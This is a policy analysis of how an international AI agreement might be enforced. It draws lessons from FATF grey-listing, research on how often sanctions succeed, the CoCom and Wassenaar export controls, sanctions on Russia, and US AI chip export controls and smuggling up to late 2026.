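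FATF (2024) responded to such complaints by changing whom it reviews. It now gives priority to its own members, high-income countries and countries with more than $10 billion in financial assets. It reviews the least developed countries only if they pose a significant risk, and may then give them two years to improve before listing them. It expected the changes to halve the number of low-capacity countries on the list. The Tribune's *FATF countries agree on global action against evolving financial crime threats* (2026) reports that in October 2026 FATF also agreed to tailor its assessments to low-capacity countries. Criminals may respond to this leniency by moving their money to countries that FATF no longer examines closely, which is tolerable if the sums are small.

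Critics also say that powerful countries decide who gets listed. In 2018 China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey opposed an American-backed proposal to grey-list Pakistan, and FATF listed Pakistan only after that opposition weakened. FATF suspended Russia's membership in February 2023 but has put it on neither list, according to *FATF*, a report by the Russian state outlet Вести.ru. The European Commission put Russia on its own high-risk list in 2025. The United States received the lowest grade for transparency about company ownership in 2016 but has never been on the grey list.

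FATF can reasonably argue that its numerical thresholds for reviewing a country leave less room for favouritism than a simple vote would, and that one bad grade is not enough for a listing. It has also listed its own members, including Turkey and South Africa. But the members still make the final decision by consensus, and a country with powerful allies has a better chance of avoiding a listing at that stage.

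### What an AI rating body would have to observe

Inspectors from an AI rating body could read a country's laws in a few weeks, but they would learn more from what its regulator had done, such as how many licences it had refused, how often it had visited data centres without warning and whether it had ever stopped a training run. They could compare the chips in a sample of data centres with sales records, check electricity use, and repeat some of the safety tests that developers had reported. As in the bank experiments, they could also pose as customers and try to rent enough computing power for an unlicensed training run.

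A country could still get a good grade while one of its laboratories was committing a serious violation. FATF's system and the ozone treaty can work despite some cheating, but an AI agreement might not. Inspectors would therefore have to check every large data centre and leading developer, and could rely on sampling only for the rest.

They would also have to work much faster than FATF, which evaluates each country about once a decade. A country that fails may have a year to improve before it is listed and two more to complete its plan, while a frontier data centre can be built in a few months. An AI body would need continuous reporting and the power to issue an urgent warning about a single facility, as ICAO can when it publishes a serious safety concern without waiting for the next full audit.

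Private companies would probably enforce an AI rating less vigorously than banks enforce FATF's lists. A bank that handles dirty money risks a huge fine, but a company that sells computing power to a badly regulated country risks little unless its own government has restricted the sale. The company would also lose more revenue by dropping customers, because a country trying to build frontier AI would be one of the largest buyers of chips in the world, while the banks of a small grey-listed country are minor clients for a correspondent bank in New York.

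Countries also depend less on chip suppliers than on banks, because importers need a bank every time they pay a foreign seller, whereas installed chips keep working without the company that sold them.

Governments could strengthen private enforcement by making chip sellers and cloud companies liable for customers they fail to check. Lenders and insurers might then charge more for data centres in low-rated countries. This would be closer to how banking works, and it would be most effective against commercial developers that need foreign money. It would put less pressure on a defence ministry that pays for its own data centre, because the ministry needs no foreign loan or insurance policy.

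## How often sanctions and technology embargoes have worked

A country can usually leave FATF's grey list by passing laws and training investigators. A coalition that told a government to stop building advanced AI would demand much more, and the best evidence on demands of that size comes from sanctions. For four decades, researchers have measured how often sanctions succeed, but their estimates range from about 4% to well over half, mainly because they count different things.

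### What counts as a success

*Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues, 2007) covers 174 sanctions campaigns that began between 1914 and 2000. It splits campaigns that had several targets or aims, which gives 204 cases in total. Each case gets two scores from 1 to 4, one for how far the sender (the country imposing the sanctions) got what it wanted and one for how much the sanctions contributed. A case counts as a success if the product of the two scores is at least 9. A sender that partly achieved its aim with substantial help from sanctions scores 3 × 3, which just passes. A sender that fully achieved its aim, but mainly by military force, might score 4 × 2, which counts as a failure of sanctions.

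By this measure 34% of the cases succeeded, but the rate depended on the demand.

| What the sender wanted | Cases | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A modest change of policy, such as freeing a political prisoner | 43 | 22 | 51% |
| A new government or more democracy | 80 | 25 | 31% |
| An end to a minor military venture | 19 | 4 | 21% |
| A weaker rival military | 29 | 9 | 31% |
| Another major change, such as giving up territory | 33 | 10 | 30% |
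| All cases | 204 | 70 | 34% |

Hufbauer and colleagues call a demand modest if it does not threaten the government's hold on power or its military capabilities. A demand to join an AI agreement would be modest for a country with no large AI projects, but major for a government that expects its armed forces to depend on such projects.

*Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (Pape 1997) re-examined an earlier edition of the same study, which had found 40 successes in 115 cases. Pape accepted only five of the successes, or about 4% of all cases. In his view, force had settled 18 of the other 35, and in eight there was no evidence that the target had made the concession. Six were not economic sanctions as he defines them, and three were unclear.

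Pape asks whether sanctions can change a government's policy on their own, while Hufbauer and colleagues ask whether they helped. Pape's test is more useful for a coalition that has ruled out force, but it can be too strict, since a government facing both sanctions and an army may give in partly because of the sanctions. Hufbauer and colleagues acknowledge that their ratings involve a good deal of judgement. They rate the end of apartheid in South Africa as a full success to which sanctions contributed substantially, but someone who gave more credit to domestic opposition could reasonably rate it lower.

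The Global Sanctions Data Base is the largest current collection of sanctions cases. Its fourth release, described in *The Global Sanctions Data Base* (Yalcin, Felbermayr and colleagues, 2025), has 1,547 cases from 1950 to 2023. For each aim of a sanction, the database records total success, partial success, a negotiated settlement, failure or "ongoing". Ongoing cases make it hard to state a single success rate. Suppose that out of 100 sanctions, 20 have succeeded, 10 have ended in settlements, 30 have failed and 40 are still in force. The success rate is 20% of all the sanctions or 33% of those that have ended. Counting settlements as successes raises the second figure to 50%.

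Ongoing sanctions now make up a larger share of all sanctions than ever before, because governments keep adding new ones and seldom lift old ones. Yalcin and colleagues suggest that this may reflect a commitment to long-term pressure. Seldom lifting sanctions also weakens coercion, because targets have less reason to expect relief if they comply.

### Threats that senders never had to carry out

Most counts of successful sanctions leave out governments that gave in before any sanctions began. Suppose a country threatens sanctions 100 times. Fifty targets give in straight away. The country backs down in another 20 cases and imposes sanctions in the remaining 30, nine of which succeed. The success rate is 30% if we count only the imposed sanctions, but 59% if we count every threat. Imposed sanctions succeed less often because the targets most willing to give in have already done so.

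Drezner (2003), in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion*, found that threats of sanctions succeeded more often than imposed sanctions in 195 cases in which the United States threatened or imposed sanctions over trade barriers, workers' rights or the environment. He chose these disputes because American officials follow a formal procedure that makes their threats visible, whereas the governments on both sides of a security dispute often keep threats secret. The United States never imposed the sanctions in 69% of the cases, and the target made significant concessions in 66.7% of those. When the United States did impose sanctions, the success rate was 41.7%.

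The reasoning is that sanctions cost both sides money, so a government that expects to give in eventually does better to give in at once. It will hold out if it doubts the sender is serious, or if it fears one concession will invite further demands. Drezner thinks the same reasoning applies to security disputes, although the overall success rate may be lower there. His figures are therefore better evidence that studies undercount successful threats than that two-thirds of threats over AI would work. He also points out that senders may not threaten governments they expect to refuse, which would make threats look more effective than they are.

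The Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions (TIES) data set covers a wider range of disputes. Its 2014 version, by Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi, contains 1,412 cases of threatened or imposed sanctions from 1945 to 2005. Many are also trade disputes, and their success rate again depends heavily on how one counts settlements. The Global Sanctions Data Base has newer cases but does not record threats.

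Members of an AI treaty might likewise use its trade ban mainly against governments that had already decided to accept the loss of trade. If the ban rarely changed those governments' behavior, that would not prove that the rule had failed to influence others.

### When sanctions are more likely to work

Sanctions seem to work more often when the sender and target were previously on good terms. Hufbauer and colleagues found that they succeeded in 46% of cases between friendly countries and 19% between hostile ones. Seven of the nine successes against hostile targets also involved military force or the threat of it. A friendly government usually has more trade and aid to lose, and it has less reason to fear that giving in will make it look weak in the next dispute.

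Successful sanctions also cost the target more, averaging 3.3% of national income compared with 1.6% for failed ones. These averages exclude Iraq, whose losses were exceptionally large. Hufbauer and colleagues recommend imposing the full measures at once, because gradual pressure gives the target time to find other suppliers and rally its public. Successful campaigns lasted 4.4 years on average and failed ones 8.4, but part of this difference arises because senders usually stop once they get what they want.

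A Kiel Institute study of sanctions since 1920, described in a press release on idw, estimates that blocking trade worth 1% of a country's GDP reduces its GDP by 0.3% on average. At that rate, a loss of 3.3% would require blocking trade worth about 11% of GDP. Few countries buy or sell nearly that much AI hardware and software, so a ban limited to AI would probably cause a much smaller loss at first. The loss could grow if the rest of the economy came to depend on AI.

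Support from an international institution may also help. In *Coercive Cooperation* (1992), Martin found that other countries were more likely to join in when an institution had called for sanctions and when the leading sender was visibly bearing costs itself. Bapat and Morgan (2009) found in the TIES data that sanctions by several countries succeeded more often than sanctions by one. *Determinants of Sanctions Effectiveness* (Bapat and colleagues, 2013) tested many possible explanations for the success of both threatened and imposed sanctions. According to a summary of the paper, only severe costs to the target and the involvement of an institution mattered consistently. The apparent effects of other factors depended on the choice of statistical model.

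Hufbauer and colleagues found less evidence that institutions help. An organisation to which both sides belonged supported the sanctions in 21% of successes and 22% of failures. Such support seemed to help with the most ambitious demands, where senders need more partners, but waiting for an organisation to agree can delay or weaken the measures. Demena and van Bergeijk (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of Determinants of Success and Failure of Economic Sanctions*, compared 37 studies and found no consensus on how trade ties, earlier relations or duration affect success. The studies disagreed mainly because they used different data and methods, but their authors' characteristics also made a difference. These conditions are useful for judging a plan but not for calculating its chances of success.

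Past sanctions suggest that China would be a very difficult target. In Hufbauer and colleagues' median case, the sender's economy was about 105 times larger than the target's, whereas China's economy is well over half the size of America's. Relations are already poor, and limiting frontier AI would be a major demand. Sanctions also succeeded in 28% of cases against autocracies, compared with 47% against democracies. A small country that hosts foreign data centres and trades mainly with coalition members would be much easier to influence.

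### Harm to civilians and the turn to targeted sanctions

The United Nations imposed an almost complete trade embargo on Iraq in August 1990, after Iraq invaded Kuwait. According to Pape, Hufbauer and Schott told Congress that December that sanctions would probably force Iraq out, but that history suggested this would take one or two years. The American-led coalition went to war in January, so their prediction was never tested. The embargo continued until 2003, but its main purpose became making Iraq give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes.

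The embargo was more effective at denying Iraq these weapons than most governments realised. After the American invasion in 2003, investigators found no stockpiles. Inspections and bombing had contributed too, but Iraq had not been able to rebuild what it lost. Before the war, American officials had treated gaps in the evidence as signs of hidden weapons. An embargo can succeed in this way without reassuring the governments that imposed it, especially when inspectors are not there to report the results.

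Sanctions clearly did severe damage to Iraqi civilians' living standards. Incomes collapsed, and hospitals and water systems decayed. The death toll is uncertain. A 1999 survey suggested that about half a million more young children had died than if earlier trends had continued, but Dyson and Cetorelli (2017) concluded that the Iraqi government had manipulated the survey, because later ones found no such rise.

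*Effects of International Sanctions on Age-Specific Mortality* (Rodríguez, Rendón and Weisbrot, 2025) analysed 152 countries from 1971 to 2021 and linked sanctions imposed without the UN, mainly by the United States and Europe, to about 564,000 deaths a year. It found no clear effect from UN sanctions. Countries under sanctions often also have wars or failing governments, and statistical methods cannot fully separate these causes. But even a tenth as many deaths would be a strong argument against cutting off a whole economy over AI unless the danger were extreme.

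Hurting the public is also an unreliable way to change a government's behavior. Pape argues that rulers can shift the burden onto opponents and people without political influence, and that nationalism makes many citizens more willing to endure hardship than give in to foreigners. Autocrats may even gain control over their people when imports become scarce, because they decide who gets them.

After Iraq, the Security Council largely replaced full embargoes with targeted sanctions, such as freezing the assets of named people, banning their travel, and stopping sales of weapons or diamonds. *Targeted Sanctions* (Biersteker, Eckert and Tourinho, 2016) divides the UN's use of these measures since 1991 into 63 episodes and rates how effective each was at up to three purposes: coercing the target to change its behaviour, constraining what it could do, and signalling to it and others that it had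 broken an international norm. The sanctions were effective at coercing in about 10% of episodes, and at constraining and signalling in somewhat more than a quarter.

These rates are low partly because most of the episodes concerned civil wars or terrorism, and the targets included armed groups that were already fighting for survival. Even so, UN sanctions were much better at constraining targets than at persuading them to change course. The sanctions also had side effects, even though they were targeted. In most episodes, the study found signs that corruption and crime had increased, because smuggling becomes profitable once legal trade stops.

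### How CoCom withheld technology from the Soviet bloc

Pape distinguishes sanctions from a strategic embargo, which withholds particular goods to hold back an adversary's armed forces. A strategic embargo is a form of denial, so the measure of its success is what the target managed to build and how long it took.

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) ran the longest such embargo. The United States and its allies set up the committee in Paris in 1949 and kept it going until 1994. Its members eventually included Japan, Australia and every NATO country except Iceland. CoCom had no treaty. Members agreed on three lists, covering weapons, nuclear items and industrial goods with military uses, and each government enforced the lists through its own export licences. A company that wanted to sell a listed computer to Poland first had to persuade its own government to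 apply for an exception, and any other member could then block the sale.

CoCom's largest effect was probably to slow Soviet computing. In the late 1960s the Soviet Union decided to copy IBM's computers instead of developing its own designs further. Copying meant starting behind, and without Western equipment Soviet factories struggled to make reliable chips in large numbers. By the 1980s Western estimates commonly put Soviet computers at least five years behind American ones. CoCom caused only part of this gap, because central planning would have held Soviet factories back anyway by giving them little reason to innovate.

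The Soviet Union also kept pace in nuclear weapons and missiles, and sent its best components and engineers to those programmes. A general shortage of good chips therefore harmed ordinary industry much more than the projects that most worried the West. The shortage still raised the cost of competing, and some advanced weapons that depended on electronics suffered.

### Why members broke ranks

Western European countries traded more with the Soviet bloc than the United States did, so wide controls cost them more. In the early years American officials wanted the controls to weaken the whole Soviet economy, but most allies would accept only an embargo on goods of clear military value. In 1951 Congress threatened to stop aid to countries that shipped strategic goods to the East, but presidents routinely made exceptions because they did not want to punish allies they needed. Britain and other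 CoCom members won large cuts to the embargo lists in 1954. Three years later Britain abandoned the stricter controls that CoCom applied to China, and other members followed.

The worst dispute concerned a pipeline to carry Siberian gas to Western Europe. After the Polish government imposed martial law in December 1981, President Reagan banned American companies from supplying equipment for the pipeline. In June 1982 he extended the ban to their European subsidiaries and to European companies using American technology under licence. Britain, France, Italy and West Germany told their companies to honour the contracts, and Reagan lifted the ban that November. Hufbauer and colleagues use this case to warn against sanctions that cancel existing contracts, because the affected American companies and their European subsidiaries turned against the policy. Companies whose contracts are cancelled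 are left with unsold goods and find it harder to win later business.

Individual companies also violated the embargo. In 1987 Americans learned that a subsidiary of the Japanese company Toshiba had sold the Soviet Union advanced milling machines, with computer controls from the Norwegian company Kongsberg. The US Navy believed that the machines helped the Soviets make quieter submarine propellers, although Soviet submarines had started getting quieter before the machines arrived. Congress responded by restricting imports from the companies, and Japan increased its penalties for illegal exports. A few machines may have had a lasting military effect, even though CoCom had stopped many other sales.

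A small leak of AI chips would usually matter less than a small leak of milling machines, because one machine can make propellers for years, while a frontier training run needs thousands of chips at once.

### The Wassenaar Arrangement

CoCom ended in 1994, after the Soviet Union had collapsed and member governments no longer agreed on an enemy. The Wassenaar Arrangement replaced it in 1996. Its 42 members keep common lists of weapons and dual-use goods and tell each other about certain sales and refusals. But each government decides on its own exports, and none can veto another's sale.

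Wassenaar does not name a target, and Russia has been a member from the start. Changing its lists requires consensus, so after invading Ukraine in 2022 Russia could obstruct new controls on technology that its armed forces wanted. In 2024 the United States, Britain, Japan and several other members began to adopt matching national controls on quantum computers and chipmaking equipment without waiting for consensus. This bypassed Russia's objections but left out many members. Drafters of an AI agreement that includes both the United States and China would have to consider what happens to its technical lists if either becomes the target.

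### Russia since 2022

More than 30 countries restricted exports to Russia after its invasion of Ukraine, focusing on electronics that investigators had found in Russian missiles and drones. Most of these were ordinary chips also used in cars or household appliances, which many distributors sell in huge quantities. Such chips are harder to control than AI chips because officials cannot easily tell from the product who will use it.

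Russian imports of electronics fell sharply in spring 2022 but recovered. Bilousova and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges of Export Controls Enforcement*, tracked a list of goods important on the battlefield. Russia bought about $8.8 billion worth of them in the first ten months of 2023, only 10% less than in a comparable period before the sanctions. Its purchases from a wider list of industrial components fell about 29%.

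Import values understate the effect of the controls because Russia was paying higher prices. Researchers at the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies estimated that the prices of controlled goods China sold to Russia rose by 87% between 2021 and 2024, compared with 9% for similar goods sold elsewhere. If Russia had paid 87% more for everything on the battlefield list, a 10% fall in spending would have meant 52% fewer goods. This calculation is rough because the figures cover different suppliers and years, but the controls probably reduced Russia's supplies by considerably more than 10%.

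Higher prices restrain a commercial company more than an army at war. Electronics are a small part of a missile's cost, so Russia could pay double for them and keep producing. AI chips account for much of the cost of a data centre, and paying double for them would strain a commercial developer's budget. A wealthy government that considered its project vital might still pay.

Russia also changed suppliers. *Behind the Scenes* (Sher 2024), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, found that China's share of Russia's imports of high-priority goods rose from 32% in 2021 to 89% in 2023. Some of these goods were Chinese products, and others were Western-branded products that came through China or Hong Kong. Turkey, the United Arab Emirates and several of Russia's neighbours also became important routes, though for smaller amounts.

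Yalcin and colleagues measured how sanctions affected Russian trade as a whole. They used a gravity model, which predicts how much two countries will trade from factors such as the size of their economies and the barriers between them. The sanctions of 2022 and 2023 reduced Russia's trade with the countries imposing them by about 24%, relative to its trade with other countries. American and Canadian sanctions had the largest effects, and British and Japanese sanctions the smallest. Results also varied within the European Union, from large falls for Sweden, the Czech Republic and Poland to small ones for Malta, Estonia and Latvia, even though all had adopted the same measures. These figures include many goods that remained legal, so they are weak evidence of the effect on military electronics.

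Russia's trade with China, India and Turkey grew by more than ordinary rerouting would explain in Yalcin and colleagues' model. They infer that trading with these countries had become easier or cheaper, and suggest, with caution, that this might even have left Russia better off overall. That seems doubtful for technology, because Russia could sell its oil to India instead of Germany but could not find an equal replacement for every Western machine.

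### Third countries and secondary measures

In *Busted Sanctions*, Early (2015) identified two main kinds of countries that help targets of American sanctions. Some governments give aid for political reasons, as the Soviet Union did for Cuba. Others let their companies profit from trade that American companies have given up, as the United Arab Emirates did with Iran. Aid is expensive, and Soviet support for Cuba ended when the Soviet Union collapsed. Trade is profitable, so it can continue for as long as the sanctions do. Early found that American allies were often among the countries profiting, partly because they expected Washington to value the alliance too much to punish them.

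Sanctions are more likely to fail when another country helps the target. In Hufbauer and colleagues' cases, the target received significant aid from another country in 23% of failures but only 11% of successes. Sanctions lasted more than 13 years on average when the target had such a sponsor, and less than six when it did not. Sponsors may also choose targets that look able to survive sanctions, so their help may not explain the whole difference.

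The United States tried to reduce this trade with secondary measures, threatening in December 2023 to cut foreign banks off from the American financial system if they handled payments for Russia's military industry. According to Sher, Chinese exports of high-priority goods to Russia fell from about $600 million that December to roughly half that within a few months. Chinese banks stood to lose much more dollar business than they could earn from Russian customers, so many delayed or refused payments. The trade continued, but the threat reduced it more than two years of appeals to the Chinese government had.

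A coalition could use the same method against companies that supply chips to an outsider, but it would depend heavily on the dollar and therefore on the United States. Each use also gives other countries a reason to arrange payments that avoid American banks. Sabatini and Isard (2025) add that companies already struggle to follow the different sanctions of several jurisdictions, and that governments struggle to coordinate even their own departments.

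Coalitions can also weaken from within, as the one against Russia has. The Trump administration imposed sanctions on the Russian oil companies Rosneft and Lukoil in October 2025. But according to Steptoe's *Weekly Sanctions Update* (2026), it has not supported a lower cap on the price of Russian oil, and it has disbanded the task force that pursued the assets of Russian oligarchs. After the Strait of Hormuz closed in March 2026 and disrupted the oil market, the United States temporarily lifted some restrictions on Russian oil. Britain was still imposing sanctions on new Russian targets that May.

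## AI chip export controls since 2022

American restrictions on AI chips, which began in October 2022 and mainly target China, are the nearest existing test of withholding AI technology from a country. Their official purpose, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), is to limit China's ability to get technology that would modernise its armed forces. The United States wrote them to serve its own security policy and they offer China no agreement to join, so Chinese companies would still need licences even if China promised to stop training large models. The controls are useful evidence of how denial works against a large and capable outsider, but they provide little evidence about whether exclusion would persuade such a country to join an agreement.

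### Chips designed to stay under the limit

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces export controls. Its rule of 7 October 2022 covered advanced AI chips, computers that contain them and the equipment for making advanced chips, according to BIS's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023). Exporters needed a licence to send these to China, and BIS would normally refuse it. Americans also needed permission to help Chinese factories make advanced chips.

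BIS scores a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations it performs each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so it scores about 15,800.

The 2022 rule covered chips that scored at least 4,800 for processing power and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia responded with the H800, which had the H100's processing power but slower connections, and sold it to China legally. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in late 2024, on 2,048 H800s.

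BIS closed this gap in October 2023. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* explains that the new rule dropped the test of connection speed, added one for processing power relative to chip size, and extended the licence requirement to 43 countries to stop chips reaching China through them. Nvidia then designed the H20, which scored only about 2,400 but had fast memory. It ran large models well but was poor for training them. If an AI agreement defined restricted chips by a technical score, its drafters could expect chipmakers to respond with similar redesigns.

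In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security restricted high-bandwidth memory and more kinds of chipmaking equipment through its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024). The rule named in the title gives these controls most of their reach. Under it, the United States claims authority over some goods made abroad with American technology. TSMC's factories in Taiwan use American machines, so the company needs American permission to make certain chips for Chinese customers.

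### The part played by four allies

The United States could not control all chipmaking equipment by itself. For several months after October 2022, Dutch and Japanese companies could still sell China some kinds of machines that American companies could not. Japan began requiring export licences for 23 types of equipment in July 2023, without naming China. The Netherlands had never let ASML sell China its most advanced machines, and from September 2023 it also required export licences for some of the next most advanced.

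Chinese factories used the delay to stock up. In the first quarter of 2024, China accounted for 49% of ASML's machine sales, partly because customers elsewhere were buying less. ASML expects China to provide about 20% of its revenue in 2026 (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*). That is still a lot of business for the Dutch government to give up at Washington's request.

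Taiwan matters to the controls because it is home to the chipmaker TSMC. In a 2025 report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, Gregory Allen wrote that TSMC had made more than two million processor dies, the silicon cores of chips, that were ordered by other companies but ended up with the Chinese company Huawei. Huawei's best AI chip of the time used two dies, so this was enough for about a million chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), issued that January, requires chip factories to presume that certain advanced chips are restricted unless they know enough about the designer or the chip to show otherwise. Taiwan added Huawei to its own list of restricted buyers in June 2025.

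South Korea's two big memory companies, Samsung and SK Hynix, run large factories in China that need American equipment. *BIS Export Policy Shift*, by the data-centre company Introl, reports that they have lost their standing permission to import it and now depend on annual licences. The United States can therefore put pressure on an ally's companies every year, which is effective but probably unwelcome to the ally.

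None of these governments has signed a treaty on AI chips, and they have no committee like CoCom to approve each other's sales. The arrangement depends on the reach of American law and on US bargaining with one ally at a time.

### The three tiers of the diffusion rule

By 2024 Chinese companies were using large numbers of advanced chips in other countries. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, the analyst Dylan Patel said that Malaysia was adding about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity over a few years, roughly as much as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024. Much of it was for ByteDance, which owns TikTok, and other Chinese firms.

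The outgoing Biden administration responded in January 2025 with a worldwide licence requirement, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. The diffusion rule, as it is usually known, divided countries into three groups.

| Tier | Countries | Access to advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| First | The United States and 18 allies, including Britain, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan | Almost unlimited |
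| Second | Most of the world, including India, Israel, Poland and the United Arab Emirates | A national cap, with ways to get more |
| Third | China, Russia, Iran and other countries under US arms embargoes | Almost none |

A second-tier country could import chips with a combined score of up to 790 million TPP between 2025 and the end of 2027. Small orders were exempt. According to *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, one buyer could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year (about 1,700 H100s) under this exception.

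Poland's cap, for example, came to about 50,000 H100s, or 22,000 of Nvidia's faster B200s. If a Polish university wanted 1,500 H100s, its order would be exempt. If two cloud companies wanted 30,000 and 25,000, their orders would together exceed the cap by 5,000. If the company ordering 30,000 got its licences first, the other could have only 20,000.

The second company could exceed the cap by becoming a "national validated end user". It would have to meet American security standards, and *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025), by the law firm Hughes Hubbard & Reed, advises reconsidering any business with embargoed countries. The company could then import about 320,000 H100s by itself, more than six times the national cap. The Polish government could also double the national cap by signing an agreement with Washington on export controls and technology security.

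Cloud companies headquartered in the United States or an allied country had a third route. They could become "universal" validated end users and build data centres in many countries under one authorisation, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025). An American company with this status could place no more than 7% of its AI computing power in any one second-tier country and had to keep at least half in the United States.

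This is the most detailed system of graded access to AI chips that any government has written. An AI coalition could reuse much of it but would need to change the conditions. A Polish company could earn more chips by guarding them well and avoiding Chinese partners, but not by limiting what it trained. At 40% utilization, Poland's 50,000 H100s could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about two months, a hundred times the limit in MIRI's draft agreement.

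### Why the rule never took effect

The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the diffusion rule, most of which was due to take effect days later. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes protests against the rule from industry and American partners and allies. BIS raised similar objections at the time, arguing that the rule would stifle innovation, burden companies with paperwork, and damage relations with dozens of countries by treating them as second-tier.

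The complaint about status was reasonable. The rule put ten members of the European Union in the first tier and the other seventeen in the second, although they share a single market. Poland, a NATO ally, had the same cap as countries with no defence ties to Washington, and there was no published standard it could meet to move up to the first tier. FATF also lists countries in public, but it tells those on its grey list what they must do to leave.

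The administration promised a replacement and took 18 months to produce one. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* describes this as discarding the old policy before having a new one. In the meantime, companies in places such as Singapore could buy advanced chips without a licence and rent computing power to Chinese customers. Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips* attributes the rapid growth of data centres in those places to this gap.

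In early 2026, BIS finished a draft rule that would have required American approval for AI chip exports worldwide, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026). Business Today's *US withdraws proposed rule on global AI chip exports* (2026) reports that one version would have made foreign governments' access depend on their investing in the United States. The Commerce Department sent the draft to other agencies in late February and withdrew it on 13 March without giving a reason.

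### Selling to China again

American policy on direct sales to China changed direction even more often. The government stopped sales of the H20 in April 2025, which led Nvidia to write off about $4.5 billion, mostly for stock it could no longer sell. Three months later the administration said it would allow sales again (Becher, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). It then asked for 15% of the revenue, but by that time Chinese officials were telling companies not to buy the chip.

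On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, which has about the same processing power as the H100 and more memory. The government would take 25% of the revenue. The Bureau of Industry and Security now reviews applications for the H200 and similar chips case by case under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). According to the law firm Pillsbury, the conditions are that an independent laboratory in the United States must test samples, the buyer must have procedures to keep out unauthorised users, and shipments of a product to China may not exceed half of what American customers receive.

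BIS had approved the sale of 879,868 chips to Chinese companies by 11 May 2026, about a quarter of the 3.4 million that Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee. BIS also refused more than 1.1 million chips that ByteDance and Alibaba wanted for data centres in South-East Asia, according to *US-Exportgenehmigungen* on the German-language site HeadTopics. Tencent received approval for 150,000 chips and Alibaba for 75,000, according to *Mỹ chưa cần siết thêm hạn chế xuất khẩu chip Nvidia* in the Vietnamese newspaper Báo Quảng Ninh.

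To put this in proportion, the approvals for China came to more than 17 times the diffusion rule's three-year cap for Poland.

Very few of the chips reached China. AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reports that BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress on 14 July that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s so far. Licences took more than half a year, and China at first blocked the imports. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reports that Nvidia stopped selling the chip to China in November. For much of 2026, the Chinese government itself partly limited the country's access to H200s because it did not want Chinese companies to rely on a supplier that Washington could cut off.

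### The rule of November 2026

The replacement for the diffusion rule took effect on 19 November 2026 and deals mainly with Chinese companies that rent chips abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the rule as written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. In *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale sees this as a sign that the agencies disagreed about issuing the rule.

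The rule works in steps:

1. A supplier that wants to send advanced chips to a data centre has to find out who the centre's customers are and who owns them.
2. If the centre will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China or another restricted country, the supplier needs a licence. Operators cannot avoid this limit, the 750 or so H100s mentioned earlier, by splitting the work between linked sites.
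3. If the centre cannot or will not identify its customers, the law treats the supplier as knowing that a licence is necessary.
4. BIS considers each application individually. Centres that already served such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

Computing power used only to recommend products or content is exempt if the operator files a report. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) notes that this exemption may help social media and shopping companies. It is also the hardest part to check, because the chips that rank videos could also train a language model.

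Any advanced chip going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now needs a licence, unless it is for an American-owned company that meets reporting requirements. BIS says these countries present a higher than normal risk of diversion. According to The Vanguard USA, BIS may also restrict imports from countries whose governments tolerate evasion, as a secondary measure.

BIS also claims that part of this was already illegal. Holland & Knight explain that, in BIS's view, the 2023 rule covered chips for any data centre in which a Chinese-owned company used more than half the computing power. WilmerHale points out that BIS used to advise that export controls did not apply to providing computing capacity, and had asked Congress for a law to change this. Companies that followed the earlier advice may now have to report themselves. A coalition that wants foreign companies to enforce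 its rules will need to be more predictable than BIS has been.

Congress may tighten the controls again. Eastland reports that on 3 December 2026 the last committee chairman whose approval was needed agreed to add three bills to the annual defence bill. The bills, which were not yet law in early December, would let Congress block licences for AI chips, require chipmakers to build in a way to check each chip's location, and press allies to stop servicing chipmaking machines in China.

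### How many chips were diverted

Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, and estimates vary widely. In a report for the Center for a New American Security, Grunewald and Fist (2025) estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand reached China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The Financial Times reported that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia's restricted chips entered China in the three months after the April 2025 ban on the H20.

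Court cases give a minimum for smuggling, because they include only what investigators have found. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three people associated with the server maker Super Micro Computer, including a co-founder, over an alleged scheme to divert about $2.5 billion of American technology to China. That sum would buy about 80,000 H100s at roughly $31,000 each, the 2025 price that Scher and colleagues' figures imply, though servers also contain other expensive parts. The Justice Department announced another case, involving $160 million of chips, in December 2025.

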